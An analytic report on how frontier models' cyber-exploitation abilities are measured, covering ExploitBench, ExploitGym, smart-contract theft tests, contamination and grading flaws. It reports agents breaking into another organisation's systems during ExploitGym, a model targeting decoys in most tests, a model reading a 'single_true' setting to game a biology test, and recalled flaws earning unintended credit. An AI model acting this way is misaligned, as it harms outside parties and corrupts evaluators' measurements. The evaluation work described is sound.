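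Even for one model, token counts are an imperfect guide to cost, because developers usually charge less for text the model reads than for text it writes. With GPT-5.4 mini, the model used in *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026), an input token costs a sixth as much as an output token. At those prices, a run that reads 9 million tokens and writes 1 million costs $11.25, while one that reads 5 million and writes 5 million costs $26.25.

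For someone who can keep trying, the cost per success may matter more than the success rate. Irregular calculates it by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. A model that succeeds in half of its attempts, at $10 an attempt, costs $20 per success on average. Another that succeeds in a fifth of its attempts, at $2 an attempt, costs $10 per success.

### Two versions of Mythos Preview

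The claim that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview rested partly on AISI's April results, which came from the weaker of the two Mythos Preview checkpoints it tested. Epoch AI labels the two checkpoints "Early" and "April", and says Project Glasswing participants received the April version.

*How good is Mythos?* appeared about four weeks after the announcement and relied on AISI's first results. Epoch AI agrees that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, so the post may have been right about that version. But Epoch AI finds that the April version, which Anthropic's partners were using, is much better than GPT-5.5 at exploit development, so the early comparisons understated its lead.

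Later data still mix the two versions. Epoch AI's index includes Microsoft's CTI-REALM, which tests whether a model can write rules for detecting attacks, and the Mythos Preview score on that benchmark comes from the early checkpoint. *How good is Mythos?* used the same result as part of its evidence that the model was close to the existing trend. Anyone combining scores from several tests should therefore check the model's version as well as its name.

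### Splitting a twelve-point gain

Suppose a company announces that its new model scores 60% on a set of 200 CTF tasks, compared with 48% for the old one. The old score is a year old and comes from a simple scaffold with a cap of 2 million tokens. The new model ran in a better scaffold with a cap of 20 million. To find out how much of the gain belongs to the model, the company runs each model in both set-ups:

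| | Old set-up | New set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 48% | 55% |
| New model | 51% | 60% |

Rerunning the old model in the new set-up raises its score to 55%, so 7 points of the 12-point gain come from the budget and scaffold, and 5 from the model. To separate the effects of the budget and the scaffold, the company could run the old model with the larger budget in the old scaffold. If it scored 53%, the budget would account for 5 of the 7 points and the scaffold for the other 2.

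The new model leads by 5 points in the new set-up but only 3 in the old one, because it gains more from the extra tokens and improved scaffold than the earlier model does. The 5-point lead better reflects what people can do with the models now, while the 3-point lead can be compared with results from the previous year. The original 12-point gap doesn't measure the difference between the models in either set-up.

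The correction also makes it less certain that the new model is better. With 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points if we treat the two scores as independent. The announced gain was 2.4 times the standard error, so it looked unlikely to be luck. The corrected difference of 5 points is only about one standard error, and its 95% interval runs from roughly −5 to 15 points. Comparing the models task by task would narrow this interval, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the company would need about 375 tasks for the interval around a 5-point lead to exclude zero.

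Rerunning the old model doesn't have to be expensive. AISI's attempts, capped at 50 million tokens, cost about $10 each on average. At that price, one attempt at each of the 200 tasks would cost $2,000. If the company no longer has access to the old model, it can run the new one in the old set-up and report the 3-point difference.

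## What did harder tests show once the older ones were nearly solved?

A test can separate two models only if it contains tasks that one of them fails. Suppose one model can solve security puzzles that take an expert up to ten hours, while another can solve only those that take up to two. If the hardest puzzle on the test takes an expert one hour, both models score 100%, so saturation can hide a large gap. Faulty tasks can also cause a test to saturate below 100%, as on CyberGym.

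Cybench consists of 40 professional-level CTF tasks from four competitions, which its designers chose partly because they were recent in 2024. Epoch AI judges that Mythos Preview essentially saturates it. Two models that solve all 40 tasks both score 100%, but one may still be better at tasks of this kind. A model that solves 93% of such tasks on average would get a perfect score about one time in 20. The tie also doesn't show whether one model is far ahead on harder tasks.

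Early comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 had the same problem. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public test of exploit development was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced the model. Two harder tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared in May.

### How far models got with browser flaws

A very hard test can hide differences too, because every model that fails it scores zero. ExploitBench avoids this by giving partial credit for each flaw in Chrome's V8 engine. Its 16 capabilities fall into five tiers, from easiest to hardest:

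- reaching the code that the repair changed (2 capabilities)
- triggering the flaw (3)
- gaining control over data inside V8's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a web page's data away from the rest of the program's memory (4)
- reading or changing memory outside the sandbox (5)
- redirecting the program and running arbitrary code (2)

A program checks each capability. For the harder tiers, it uses random values that change between rounds, and the model's submission has to work in all three rounds. An exploit that relies on a fixed memory address therefore fails. *ExploitBench* reports that 429 submissions in the main comparison contained such addresses, and none earned credit.

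Each model had three trials of up to 300 turns on each of the 41 flaws. Based on each model's best results across the three trials, the table shows the number of flaws on which it gained at least one capability in each of the first four tiers, and the number on which it ran arbitrary code.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside it | Arbitrary code execution |
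|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In another set of three trials, the scaffold automatically nudged models, for example when they stopped early. Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 16 flaws. Cheng and colleagues combine the two sets to get 21 of 41. No other model on the same scaffold achieved arbitrary code execution in either set. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex CLI, was the only model to achieve it in a proprietary scaffold. The May paper credits GPT-5.5 with one flaw there, while the leaderboard that Cheng and colleagues cite lists two.

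Luck can't explain a gap this wide, even with a sample of only 41 flaws. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 of them without nudges, a rate of 44%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29% to 59%. A model that succeeded on none of the 41 probably has a true rate below about 7%.

The comparison does not include Opus 4.6, Anthropic's baseline in April, so the closest substitute is its successor, Opus 4.7. Cheng and colleagues add that models before Opus 4.6 made no progress inside the sandbox, so some of the advance came before Mythos Preview.

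### Partial progress by the other models

The gap looks much smaller on the leaderboard's main score, which Epoch AI explains is the average share of the 16 capabilities a model reaches. The Decoder reported in May that Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 capabilities without nudges, compared with 4.30 for GPT-5.5. A reader might conclude from those averages alone that Mythos Preview was a bit more than twice as good, and from the counts for arbitrary code execution alone that the other models could do almost nothing.

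The average shows that they could do a good deal, but it gives every capability equal weight, and nine of the 16 don't require the model to leave the sandbox. A model that gained only those nine capabilities on every flaw would average 9 out of 16. That is close to Mythos Preview's score, but the difference between the two models would be enormous for an attacker.

Steady improvement at each stage of an exploit can produce a sudden rise in complete exploits, so such a rise doesn't have to mean that a model has acquired a new skill. If an exploit has four stages and a model gets through each of them half the time, it completes the exploit about 6% of the time. If it improves to 80% at every stage, it completes the exploit about 41% of the time.

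That explanation doesn't fit these results very well. Once Opus 4.7 had triggered a flaw, it gained control inside the sandbox on 12 of 24 flaws. It then got outside the sandbox on none of those 12, whereas Mythos Preview did so on 21 of 35. If Opus 4.7 had succeeded at half Mythos Preview's rate, we would expect three or four successes, and the chance of none would be only about 1%. Its weakness therefore seems concentrated in getting out of the sandbox. Mythos Preview was much more reliable at this step, but the ability wasn't entirely new. Opus 4.7 got out on one flaw when nudged, and GPT-5.5 did so on two without nudges.

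More turns probably wouldn't have let the weaker models catch up with Mythos Preview. *ExploitBench* notes that their failed runs ended with widely varying numbers of turns left, instead of mostly ending at the limit. The difference in cost matters more, because an attempt by Mythos Preview cost $204 on average, compared with $51 for GPT-5.5 and $30 for Opus 4.7. For the same money, GPT-5.5 could have made four attempts for each one by Mythos Preview. But GPT-5.5 had already had nine attempts at each flaw across the standard, nudged and Codex set-ups, and the paper records only one case of arbitrary code execution.

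Success on ExploitBench falls short of a working attack on a Chrome user. The model starts with the fix, which points to the flaw and sometimes includes a test that triggers it. Cheng and colleagues liken running arbitrary code in V8 to taking control of a single browser tab. The benchmark also doesn't measure whether an exploit would work on a slightly different version of the browser or escape detection.

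### ExploitGym and the choice of baseline

*ExploitGym* covers many more kinds of software. Of its 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It has two hours to retrieve a secret string that it can read only by running unauthorised code. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt to check whether the model used the intended flaw.

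After the standard runs, which switch off the usual security protections, the researchers reran each model's solved tasks with the protections on.

| Model | Intended flaw | Any flaw | Intended flaw, protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 210 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 65 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 9 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited more than ten times as many intended flaws as Opus 4.6, and more than six times as many when any flaw counts. But GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 4.6 on this test. The version of GPT-5.4 that the team tested dates from 5 March, a month before Anthropic's announcement, and it exploited 54 flaws. Mythos Preview's gain over GPT-5.4 is about threefold, which is still large and is the better measure of how far it advanced the field as a whole.

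More time would not have helped Opus 4.6 much. With six hours per task, it levelled off at about 15 successes within the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. Opus 4.7's low score is harder to interpret, because some of its failures may have come from giving up too soon, which a different prompt might have changed. It often stopped early on the grounds that a flaw was impossible to exploit, and it spent an average of 14 minutes on each task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. In the main comparison, each model had only one attempt per task.

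Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends on which flaws count. Of the intended flaws, both models exploited the same 91, Mythos Preview alone exploited another 66, and GPT-5.5 alone exploited another 29. The standard error of the difference, calculated task by task, is about 10 flaws, so Mythos Preview's lead of 37 is unlikely to be luck. When any flaw counts, the lead shrinks to 16 flaws, or 1.8 percentage points, which is less than one standard error if we treat the two scores as independent.

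GPT-5.5 was also ahead on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12. The researchers consider kernel exploits an especially strong sign of advanced skill, because they are hard to debug and often depend on timing that an attacker can't fully control. The sceptics' claim that the two models were about level therefore has some support even on a test that was far from saturated.

Counting any flaw makes sense for judging what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker doesn't care which weakness they use. Counting only the intended flaw is better for comparing models on the same problem, or for a defender who needs to know how serious a particular flaw is. Successes that used other flaws also give a little evidence about vulnerability discovery. In some runs the model noticed a more useful flaw nearby, and in others it gave up on the intended flaw and searched for a new one, though it may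 already have known about some of the older flaws.

### How many tasks are solvable?

Not every flaw in ExploitGym can lead to code execution. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI privately that they believed 60–70% of the flaws could with the protections off, which would be about 540 to 630 flaws. Epoch AI uses an estimate of 65%, or 584 flaws. By that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited 27% of the solvable flaws, GPT-5.5 21% and Opus 4.6 less than 3%.

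The number of solvable flaws is uncertain because the researchers don't have a working exploit for every flaw. Their runs, including the six-hour ones, exploited 239 in total, so at least that many are solvable. The uncertainty makes it hard to judge how close a model is to the maximum, but it doesn't change the ratio between two models' scores. Epoch AI found that its overall results didn't depend on the exact figure, provided at least half were solvable.

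### Why the two tests disagree

On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120, only 1.3 times as many. But on ExploitBench, Mythos Preview was almost alone in achieving arbitrary code execution. Much of the difference between these results comes from the protections. With them on, Mythos Preview exploited 45 flaws on ExploitGym and GPT-5.5 exploited 21, so the ratio rises to about 2.1. On the V8 flaws alone, the counts were 17 and 3, and no other model succeeded on any. This is close to the result on ExploitBench, which also tests V8 with the protections on.

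The agreement makes both results more credible, although the tests aren't fully independent. Both use V8 flaws from 2024 onwards, so they may share some. Public information about those flaws could also have helped the models. A later version of ExploitBench addresses this concern by using recent flaws.

The general claim that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploit development therefore needs some qualification. The evidence for it is strongest on V8 with its defences working. On the kernel, GPT-5.5 did better even with the protections on, with 8 successes to Mythos Preview's 3. Those numbers are small, and the rerun left out any flaw that a model had failed to exploit with the protections off.

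### Anthropic's part in the evidence

Anthropic ran both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, so both numbers in the comparison of 157 with 15 come from a company with an interest in the result. ExploitBench was scored automatically and its authors checked the transcripts, which left little room for judgement. Anthropic would have had to misreport the runs themselves to create a difference as large as 18 to 0.

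The ExploitGym results are more open to doubt. Two of the Anthropic researchers who wrote the May post also co-wrote the ExploitGym paper, though researchers from OpenAI and Google did too. According to the paper, Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, but Cheng and colleagues write that all the models had identical prompts. The paper does not measure how much the extra file helped.

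The judging also differed. For most models, two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, assessed each success, and people settled any disagreements. For the runs by Anthropic, only the Claude judge assessed successes. When the researchers checked the judges against human experts on 58 attempts, the Claude judge made two mistakes, both times accepting an exploit that had used the wrong flaw. The sample contained 28 such exploits, so its error rate on them was about 7%. At that rate, roughly five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to affect the comparison with Opus 4.6 and only a small part of the lead over GPT-5.5.

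### Later scores on ExploitBench

Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench varies between publications. In May, The Decoder reported a score with nudges of 9.90 out of 16, or 62%. By June, the score had risen to 69% on the leaderboard kept by Lee and Brumley, who created the benchmark. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* gives 74.2%, from a table OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 Sol.

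A change in scoring may be responsible. A run ends as soon as the model executes arbitrary code, even if it hasn't demonstrated every easier capability. Epoch AI gives such a run all 16 points, which raises the average of a model that often does this. Whatever the reason, scores from May and July may not be comparable, so a newer model could appear to gain 12 points over Mythos Preview without being any better.

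In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 78%. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on this test while using about a third of the output tokens. If so, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on this kind of exploit lasted about three months. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the public much sooner, though with safeguards that test developers usually switch off.

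Open models, which anyone can download, were further behind. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of the previous leader among open models, GLM-5.2, at 24% (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, compared with an average of 20 for the leading models.

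Those results can also be used to check the May claims. Two government institutes found that leading models could exploit about half of the flaws, close to the 21 that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview. This shows that the way Anthropic ran its tests doesn't explain this level of performance, though the institutes' figure can't confirm Mythos Preview's exact score because it is an average over several models.

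Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. It completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. If the institutes had reported only whether a model had ever completed the attack, Kimi K3 would have seemed equal to models that were far ahead of it on ExploitBench.

The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a scale that combines several cyber tests. Its position is less certain than the other models' positions because it is based only on ExploitBench. AISI planned to run its own tasks on Kimi K3 once Moonshot released the model's weights, the files needed to run it independently.

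### What transcripts of easy tasks can reveal

Building a harder test takes time, and ExploitBench appeared more than a month after Mythos Preview came out. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) investigates whether testers could learn more from the tests they already have. When two models solve the same task, one may go straight to the answer while the other tries several dead ends, and testers can see this difference in the transcript but not in the score.

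The researchers tested the idea on past models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. For each half-year, they treated a task as saturated if the three best models from the previous half-year had all solved it. They then tried to predict how well newer models would do on the remaining, harder tasks, using only transcripts of saturated tasks that the newer models had solved. In the most successful method, an AI judge compared pairs of transcripts from different models and decided which showed more ability.

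Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method reduced the average squared error of the predictions from 1.37 to 0.26, a factor of 5.3. In cybersecurity, where the tests were Cybench and a simpler set of CTF tasks called InterCode, the error fell from 1.39 to 0.26. However, the baseline was easy to beat because it assumed that every new model would be as capable as the average model of the previous half-year. Models have been improving steadily, so a forecast that continued the trend would probably have done better, and the benefit of reading transcripts may be smaller than the factor of 5.3 suggests.

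The method failed badly in mathematics when developers began releasing many models that reason at length before they answer, in early 2025. The judge underestimated all five reasoning models from that period, with an average squared error of 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only cut the error to 3.37, so the unfamiliar text was at most part of the problem. The cybersecurity data start in late 2025, so the researchers could not check whether the method would have failed there too.

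The method uses older models to establish how transcripts relate to ability, and that relationship is least likely to hold for a model that differs sharply from its predecessors. This is a serious weakness for anyone trying to detect a step change. If a judge had found little difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on Cybench, that would have been weak evidence that the two were equally capable.

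Access to the transcripts is another obstacle. The method's error on cybersecurity tasks rose from 0.20 to 0.75 when the researchers hid the models' reasoning, and to 0.79 when they hid the record of tool use. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI usually keep the full reasoning private. The method still beat the baseline on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with the reasoning hidden, but the researchers tried this only on coding tasks.

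## Could the score have risen more than the ability?

A model can do better on a test without getting better at the skill the test is meant to measure. It may have seen the answers during training (contamination). Its developer may have trained it so heavily on one kind of task that the gains don't extend to others. Or the scoring may give credit for solutions that the test's designers didn't intend. Rerunning the older model with the same budget and scaffold won't reveal these problems, because they come from the models' training or from the test.

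### Answers in the training data

Developers train models on public text and code, which can include analyses of past software flaws and solutions to security exercises. A newer model's training data usually includes more recent material, so it may cover flaws that were still secret when its predecessor's training data ended. One sign of this contamination is that the model solves hard tasks with surprisingly little work. Another is that its solution contains details it couldn't have got from the task. Testers can check for contamination by using tasks that became public only after every compared model's training data ended.

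GPT-6 Astra showed both signs on ExploitBench. It scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra received the description of a V8 flaw, CVE-2023-6702, and its fix, but failed to exploit the flaw. It then recalled a different flaw, CVE-2024-0517, and exploited it to run arbitrary code.

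Recalling a known flaw can be useful to an attacker, since many people run outdated software. But it is weak evidence of how the model would handle a flaw nobody has written about, which is the main concern with a model like Astra.

Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, by contrast, wrote a more reliable exploit for CVE-2023-6702 than any known publicly. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, had privately discussed the plan it used with the developer of an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. He wrote that no public information existed on the technique. Mythos Preview's successes therefore weren't all recall, though one example isn't enough to tell how often either model relied on memory.

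### Astra on newer flaws

Because of the contamination concerns, OpenAI built another version of ExploitBench from 20 high-severity V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on both versions. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5% on the newer flaws to the test's 300-turn limit and reports that the model scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. A later appendix to the system card gives Astra 31.5% on the newer flaws instead of 39.0%, without explaining the difference.

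| Test and figures used | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | 21.5 |
| Newer flaws, headline figures | 39.0% | 5.5% | 33.5 |
| Newer flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer limits | 39.0% | 11.5% | 27.5 |
| Newer flaws, also using Astra's lower figure | 31.5% | 11.5% | 20.0 |

Astra's score fell from 100% to 39% on the newer flaws, but those flaws may be harder, and OpenAI cautions that some may not allow arbitrary code execution at all. The drop therefore doesn't establish that most of Astra's public score came from memory.

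The scoring also differs. On the public version, OpenAI combines five attempts at each flaw and gives partial credit for lesser capabilities. On the newer version, it reports how often the model achieves arbitrary code execution. One attempt at each of the 20 flaws would give a multiple of 5%, so figures such as 5.5% must be averages over repeated attempts. A model with a 39% chance of success on every attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time. In practice, its successes would cluster on the easier flaws, so the rate would be lower than 92%, but the change in scoring could still explain much of the fall.

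The better test is whether Astra keeps its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on flaws that neither model could have read about. If Astra led because it had memorised old flaws, its lead should shrink or disappear on these newer ones. Astra is 20 to 33.5 points ahead on them, depending on the figures used, compared with 21.5 points on the public version. Even with the least favourable pair of figures, its odds of success are about 3.5 times those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws during the test and used them in its exploits, which it couldn't have done from memory.

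However, twenty flaws are a small sample. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the standard error of the gap is at most about 13 points. The 27.5-point gap is about twice that, and the 20-point gap is only about 1.6 times that. Astra is therefore probably better at exploiting new V8 flaws, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model that OpenAI described in the system card's appendix, scored 81.7% on the public version, about three points more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its lead disappeared on the newer flaws, where its best result was 5.5%, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's headline figure. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Sol was not clearly better at cyber tasks overall. The small public lead could have been luck, so its disappearance doesn't prove contamination.

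A gap in scores can also disappear because the new tasks are too hard for both models, so a useful set has to include some tasks that the older model can solve.

### Stealing from twelve smart contracts

Anthropic used the same kind of check for Mythos Preview on a different type of software, smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and transfer it according to fixed rules. SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with the research programme MATS and its own Fellows programme, measures how much money a model can steal from these contracts in a simulation. The model has to find the flaw itself and then develop an exploit for it.

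The updated version contains 12 contracts whose real-world exploits became known after 1 January 2026, later than the knowledge cutoff of every model tested. Each model had eight attempts at each contract, and its best result counted. Anthropic converted the stolen tokens to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview took $35 million, $15 million more than the next-best model.

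The date rule makes it unlikely that the models had read about these particular thefts. They may still have seen the contracts' code, or similar flaws in older contracts, but so could a human attacker. The result is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview can find and exploit new flaws of this kind, but weaker evidence of how much better it is than the other models.

A few contracts account for most of the $15 million gap. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, including makina, which no other model exploited. Only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited truebit. The latest models also extracted more money from the flaws they found. Mythos Preview's lead over the next-best model is about 75% in dollars, but it could be as small as 12 to 11 in contracts exploited.

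A dollar total can exaggerate a difference in ability. Suppose 11 contracts hold $1 million each and a twelfth holds $24 million. A model that exploits all 12 takes $35 million, while one that misses only the largest takes $11 million. The first model looks more than three times as capable because of a single success. When the best of eight attempts counts, that success is partly luck, since a model that exploits the largest contract in 8% of attempts has about an even chance of missing it all eight times.

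The total is still useful for estimating potential losses, because a thief would care more about one rich contract than several poor ones. The number of contracts exploited and the success rate on each would be more informative for comparing ability. Cheng and colleagues' estimate that the money taken by Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5 has doubled every 0.7 months calls for the same caution, because with so few contracts, one more success can change the trend.

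### The dispute over Mythos Preview's coding scores

Contamination is harder to rule out when the test uses old public problems. SWE-bench is a family of tests in which a model repairs bugs in open-source programs. Mythos Preview made large gains on these tests, and Anthropic claimed in its system card that "memorization is not a primary explanation" for the gains.

To support the claim, Anthropic had a Claude model judge each of Mythos Preview's repairs against the official one. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of the card's argument, the judge estimated the probability that Mythos Preview had memorised the repair. Identical code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, while similarities that any competent programmer would produce did not. After excluding the problems with suspected memorisation, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview still led Opus 4.6.

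K. Matthew Dupree objected that this method can fail if the judge makes mistakes. *How good is Mythos?* describes a simulation he wrote in which the method made a model's gain look genuine even though all of it came from memorisation. For example, suppose a new model solves 50 more problems than the old one, all from memory, and the judge catches 60% of the memorised answers. Excluding those 30 problems still leaves the new model 20 ahead, even though it has no greater ability.

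*How good is Mythos?*, a post on the blog Point Estimate, raises other objections based on the scores themselves. SWE-bench Verified, one of the tests in the family, has 500 problems. OpenAI audited 138 of them and found serious faults in 82 (59.4%), such as requiring a function name not given in the problem. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least 51 of the faulty problems.

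That result is suspicious, but some of the successes may be fair, because OpenAI described the faulty problems as extremely difficult or impossible, not as all impossible. A model might guess the missing function name if the name follows a common convention. To measure how much memorisation contributed to the gain, we would also need to know how many of the 82 problems Opus 4.6 passed.

The post also notes that the judge's median estimate of memorisation, read off Anthropic's chart, was higher for SWE-bench Pro (42%) than for SWE-bench Verified (35%). This is odd because Pro was designed to be harder to memorise than Verified, and OpenAI had found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it. Either Mythos Preview had memorised more of Pro than expected, or the judge's estimates were unreliable. The same chart implied a score of 84.8% on Pro, whereas a table in the card gave 77.8%.

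These objections mean that Anthropic's method can't rule out memorisation, but they don't show that memorisation caused the gain. A judge that flags too many solutions would exclude genuine ones as well as memorised ones, while Dupree's argument depends on the judge missing memorised ones. We don't know how often Anthropic's judge made either mistake.

*How good is Mythos?* suggests a more direct check, in which testers give the model a problem's description without the program's code and ask it to explain the repair. Testers could also give it only the first sentence of the description and ask for the rest. A model that can do either has probably seen the problem before. Neither check would catch a model that can't recite an answer but recognises it when it sees the code, so a comparison on recent bugs would still be more convincing.

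The dispute matters less for Mythos Preview's cyber abilities than for its coding. Even if the SWE-bench gains came entirely from memory, that wouldn't explain its success on the 12 smart contracts.

### Training for one kind of test

A model can also gain points without having seen any of the test's tasks if its developer trains it on many similar ones. Two experiments by a team from Monash University and Amazon show how large the effect can be. For *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 6,188 solutions that contestants had published after CTF competitions, leaving out the competitions used in their tests. They then had two copies of an AI model generate practice sessions. One played the contestant, and the other read the published solution, imitated the computer's responses and gave small hints when the contestant got stuck.

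The team used 9,464 successful sessions to train several open models. The table shows pass@1 for the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3 before and after this training.

| Test | Level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 65.9% | 82.4% |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybench | Professional | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All 323 tasks | | 22.0% | 33.4% |

In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the same team used real, working CTF tasks instead of simulated ones. They removed three tasks that overlapped with the tests. Training on 486 successful attempts raised the large Qwen3 model's average score by 9.9 points, to 31.9%. A developer could therefore raise a model's CTF scores considerably with a small amount of targeted training.

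The models also improved on CTF tasks from other competitions, at three levels of difficulty, so they had learned more than the answers to their practice tasks. But all three tests use CTFs, so the results don't show whether the models also got better at finding flaws in real programs or attacking a network. Zhuo and colleagues found that their best Cyber-Zero model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these tests, but that doesn't show it would do so at other security work.

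Some of the improvement may have come from learning to use the scaffold, because the practice sessions followed the format of the scaffold used in the tests. The Cyber-Zero experiment included a small model that other researchers had already trained for software engineering. Before the CTF training, it solved none of the 323 tasks, and afterwards it solved 46.2% of the high-school tasks. Its initial failure on even these easy tasks suggests that it had trouble working in the scaffold at all.

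The larger software-engineering model solved 12.7% of the tasks before CTF training, compared with 23.2% for a general-purpose model of the same size from a related family. This suggests that training for one kind of technical work doesn't necessarily help with another, although the two models differed in other ways.

There is a good argument against dismissing gains from targeted training. People use CTFs to learn security because they require real skills, such as reading unfamiliar code and testing ideas about how it might fail. Zhuo and colleagues observed that their trained models got stuck less often and coped better with messy output from other programs. Those improvements should be useful outside competitions. If targeted training makes a model better at breaking into real systems, the model is just as dangerous as if it had gained that ability through general training.

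The answer depends on whether the gain transfers to tasks unlike the ones the model practised on. Suppose CTF training raises a model's score on new CTF tasks by 15 points. A 12-point rise in its score on exploiting flaws in real programs would mean the training had built a broader skill, while a one-point rise would mean the model had mostly learned to do CTFs.

Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial model, because they don't have a copy from before the targeted training. But they can check whether scores rose much more on one kind of test than on others. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym's browser, kernel and ordinary-program flaws, and it beat Anthropic's other models on smart contracts. Tuning for a single test probably wouldn't produce such a broad gain. Heavy training in exploit development generally could, so the gain isn't evidence that the model improved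 as much at other security tasks.

### Credit for the wrong solution

Astra's use of a recalled flaw on ExploitBench also earned it unintended credit, because it had been given a different flaw to exploit. A large difference between a loose count and a strict one suggests this problem, as with Mythos Preview's two totals on ExploitGym. Testers can report both counts and read the records of successful attempts to see how the model reached the answer.

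Automatic scoring needs checking too. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in V8 and a similar engine, SpiderMonkey. OpenAI found that the test's public grader couldn't reliably determine whether a model's input triggered the intended flaw. For Astra, it added an AI agent that reviewed each attempt and checked whether repairing the relevant code stopped the input from working. This makes Astra's results more trustworthy, but they aren't directly comparable with those in GPT-5.6 Sol's system card, which came from the old grader.

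Sometimes a test gives away information by accident. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some early versions of the model worked out that there was only one because the name of a setting on the test computer contained "single_true". OpenAI discovered this by reading the transcripts and has since retired the test.

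A model may also attack the systems around the test instead of solving the task. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI describes an incident in which agents taking ExploitGym broke into another organisation's systems. OpenAI then built simulated tests from ExploitGym's hardest tasks and added decoys that the models weren't supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. The launch announcement gives GPT-5.6 Sol's rate as 48%.

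Unintended credit can also favour the older model. If the older model cheats more often and the scoring misses some of the cheating, the older model's score is too high and the new model's gain looks too small. For Astra's ExploitGym results, OpenAI used an updated version of the test that keeps the environment offline and prevents models from installing extra software during a run, which closes off some shortcuts for both models.

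### What private tests solve

Keeping tasks and answers secret makes it much harder for a model to memorise them or for a developer to train on them. SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, uses 262 compiled files made from 19 privately developed programs. Astra's 32-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol there is therefore hard to attribute to contamination. Irregular also saw a clear gain on its private tests of real software and hardware.

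When a test is secret, outsiders can't look for mistakes in it. OpenAI was able to find the fault in SEC-bench Pro's grader because the grader was public. While preparing their CTF experiments, Zhuo and colleagues found and repaired problems affecting 6% of the tasks in the existing tests. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine its 20 recent V8 flaws in the same way, to check how many allow arbitrary code execution or investigate why OpenAI gives two different scores for Astra. Independent researchers also can't run other companies' models on the test, and OpenAI's launch table gives results only for its own models.

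A developer can still tune a model to a private test if it owns the test. A company that runs the test on every checkpoint and releases the one with the best score is selecting for success on that test, even if the model never trains on the tasks. An outside organisation that keeps the tasks to itself and tests only finished models avoids this problem, though the public still has to trust its scoring.

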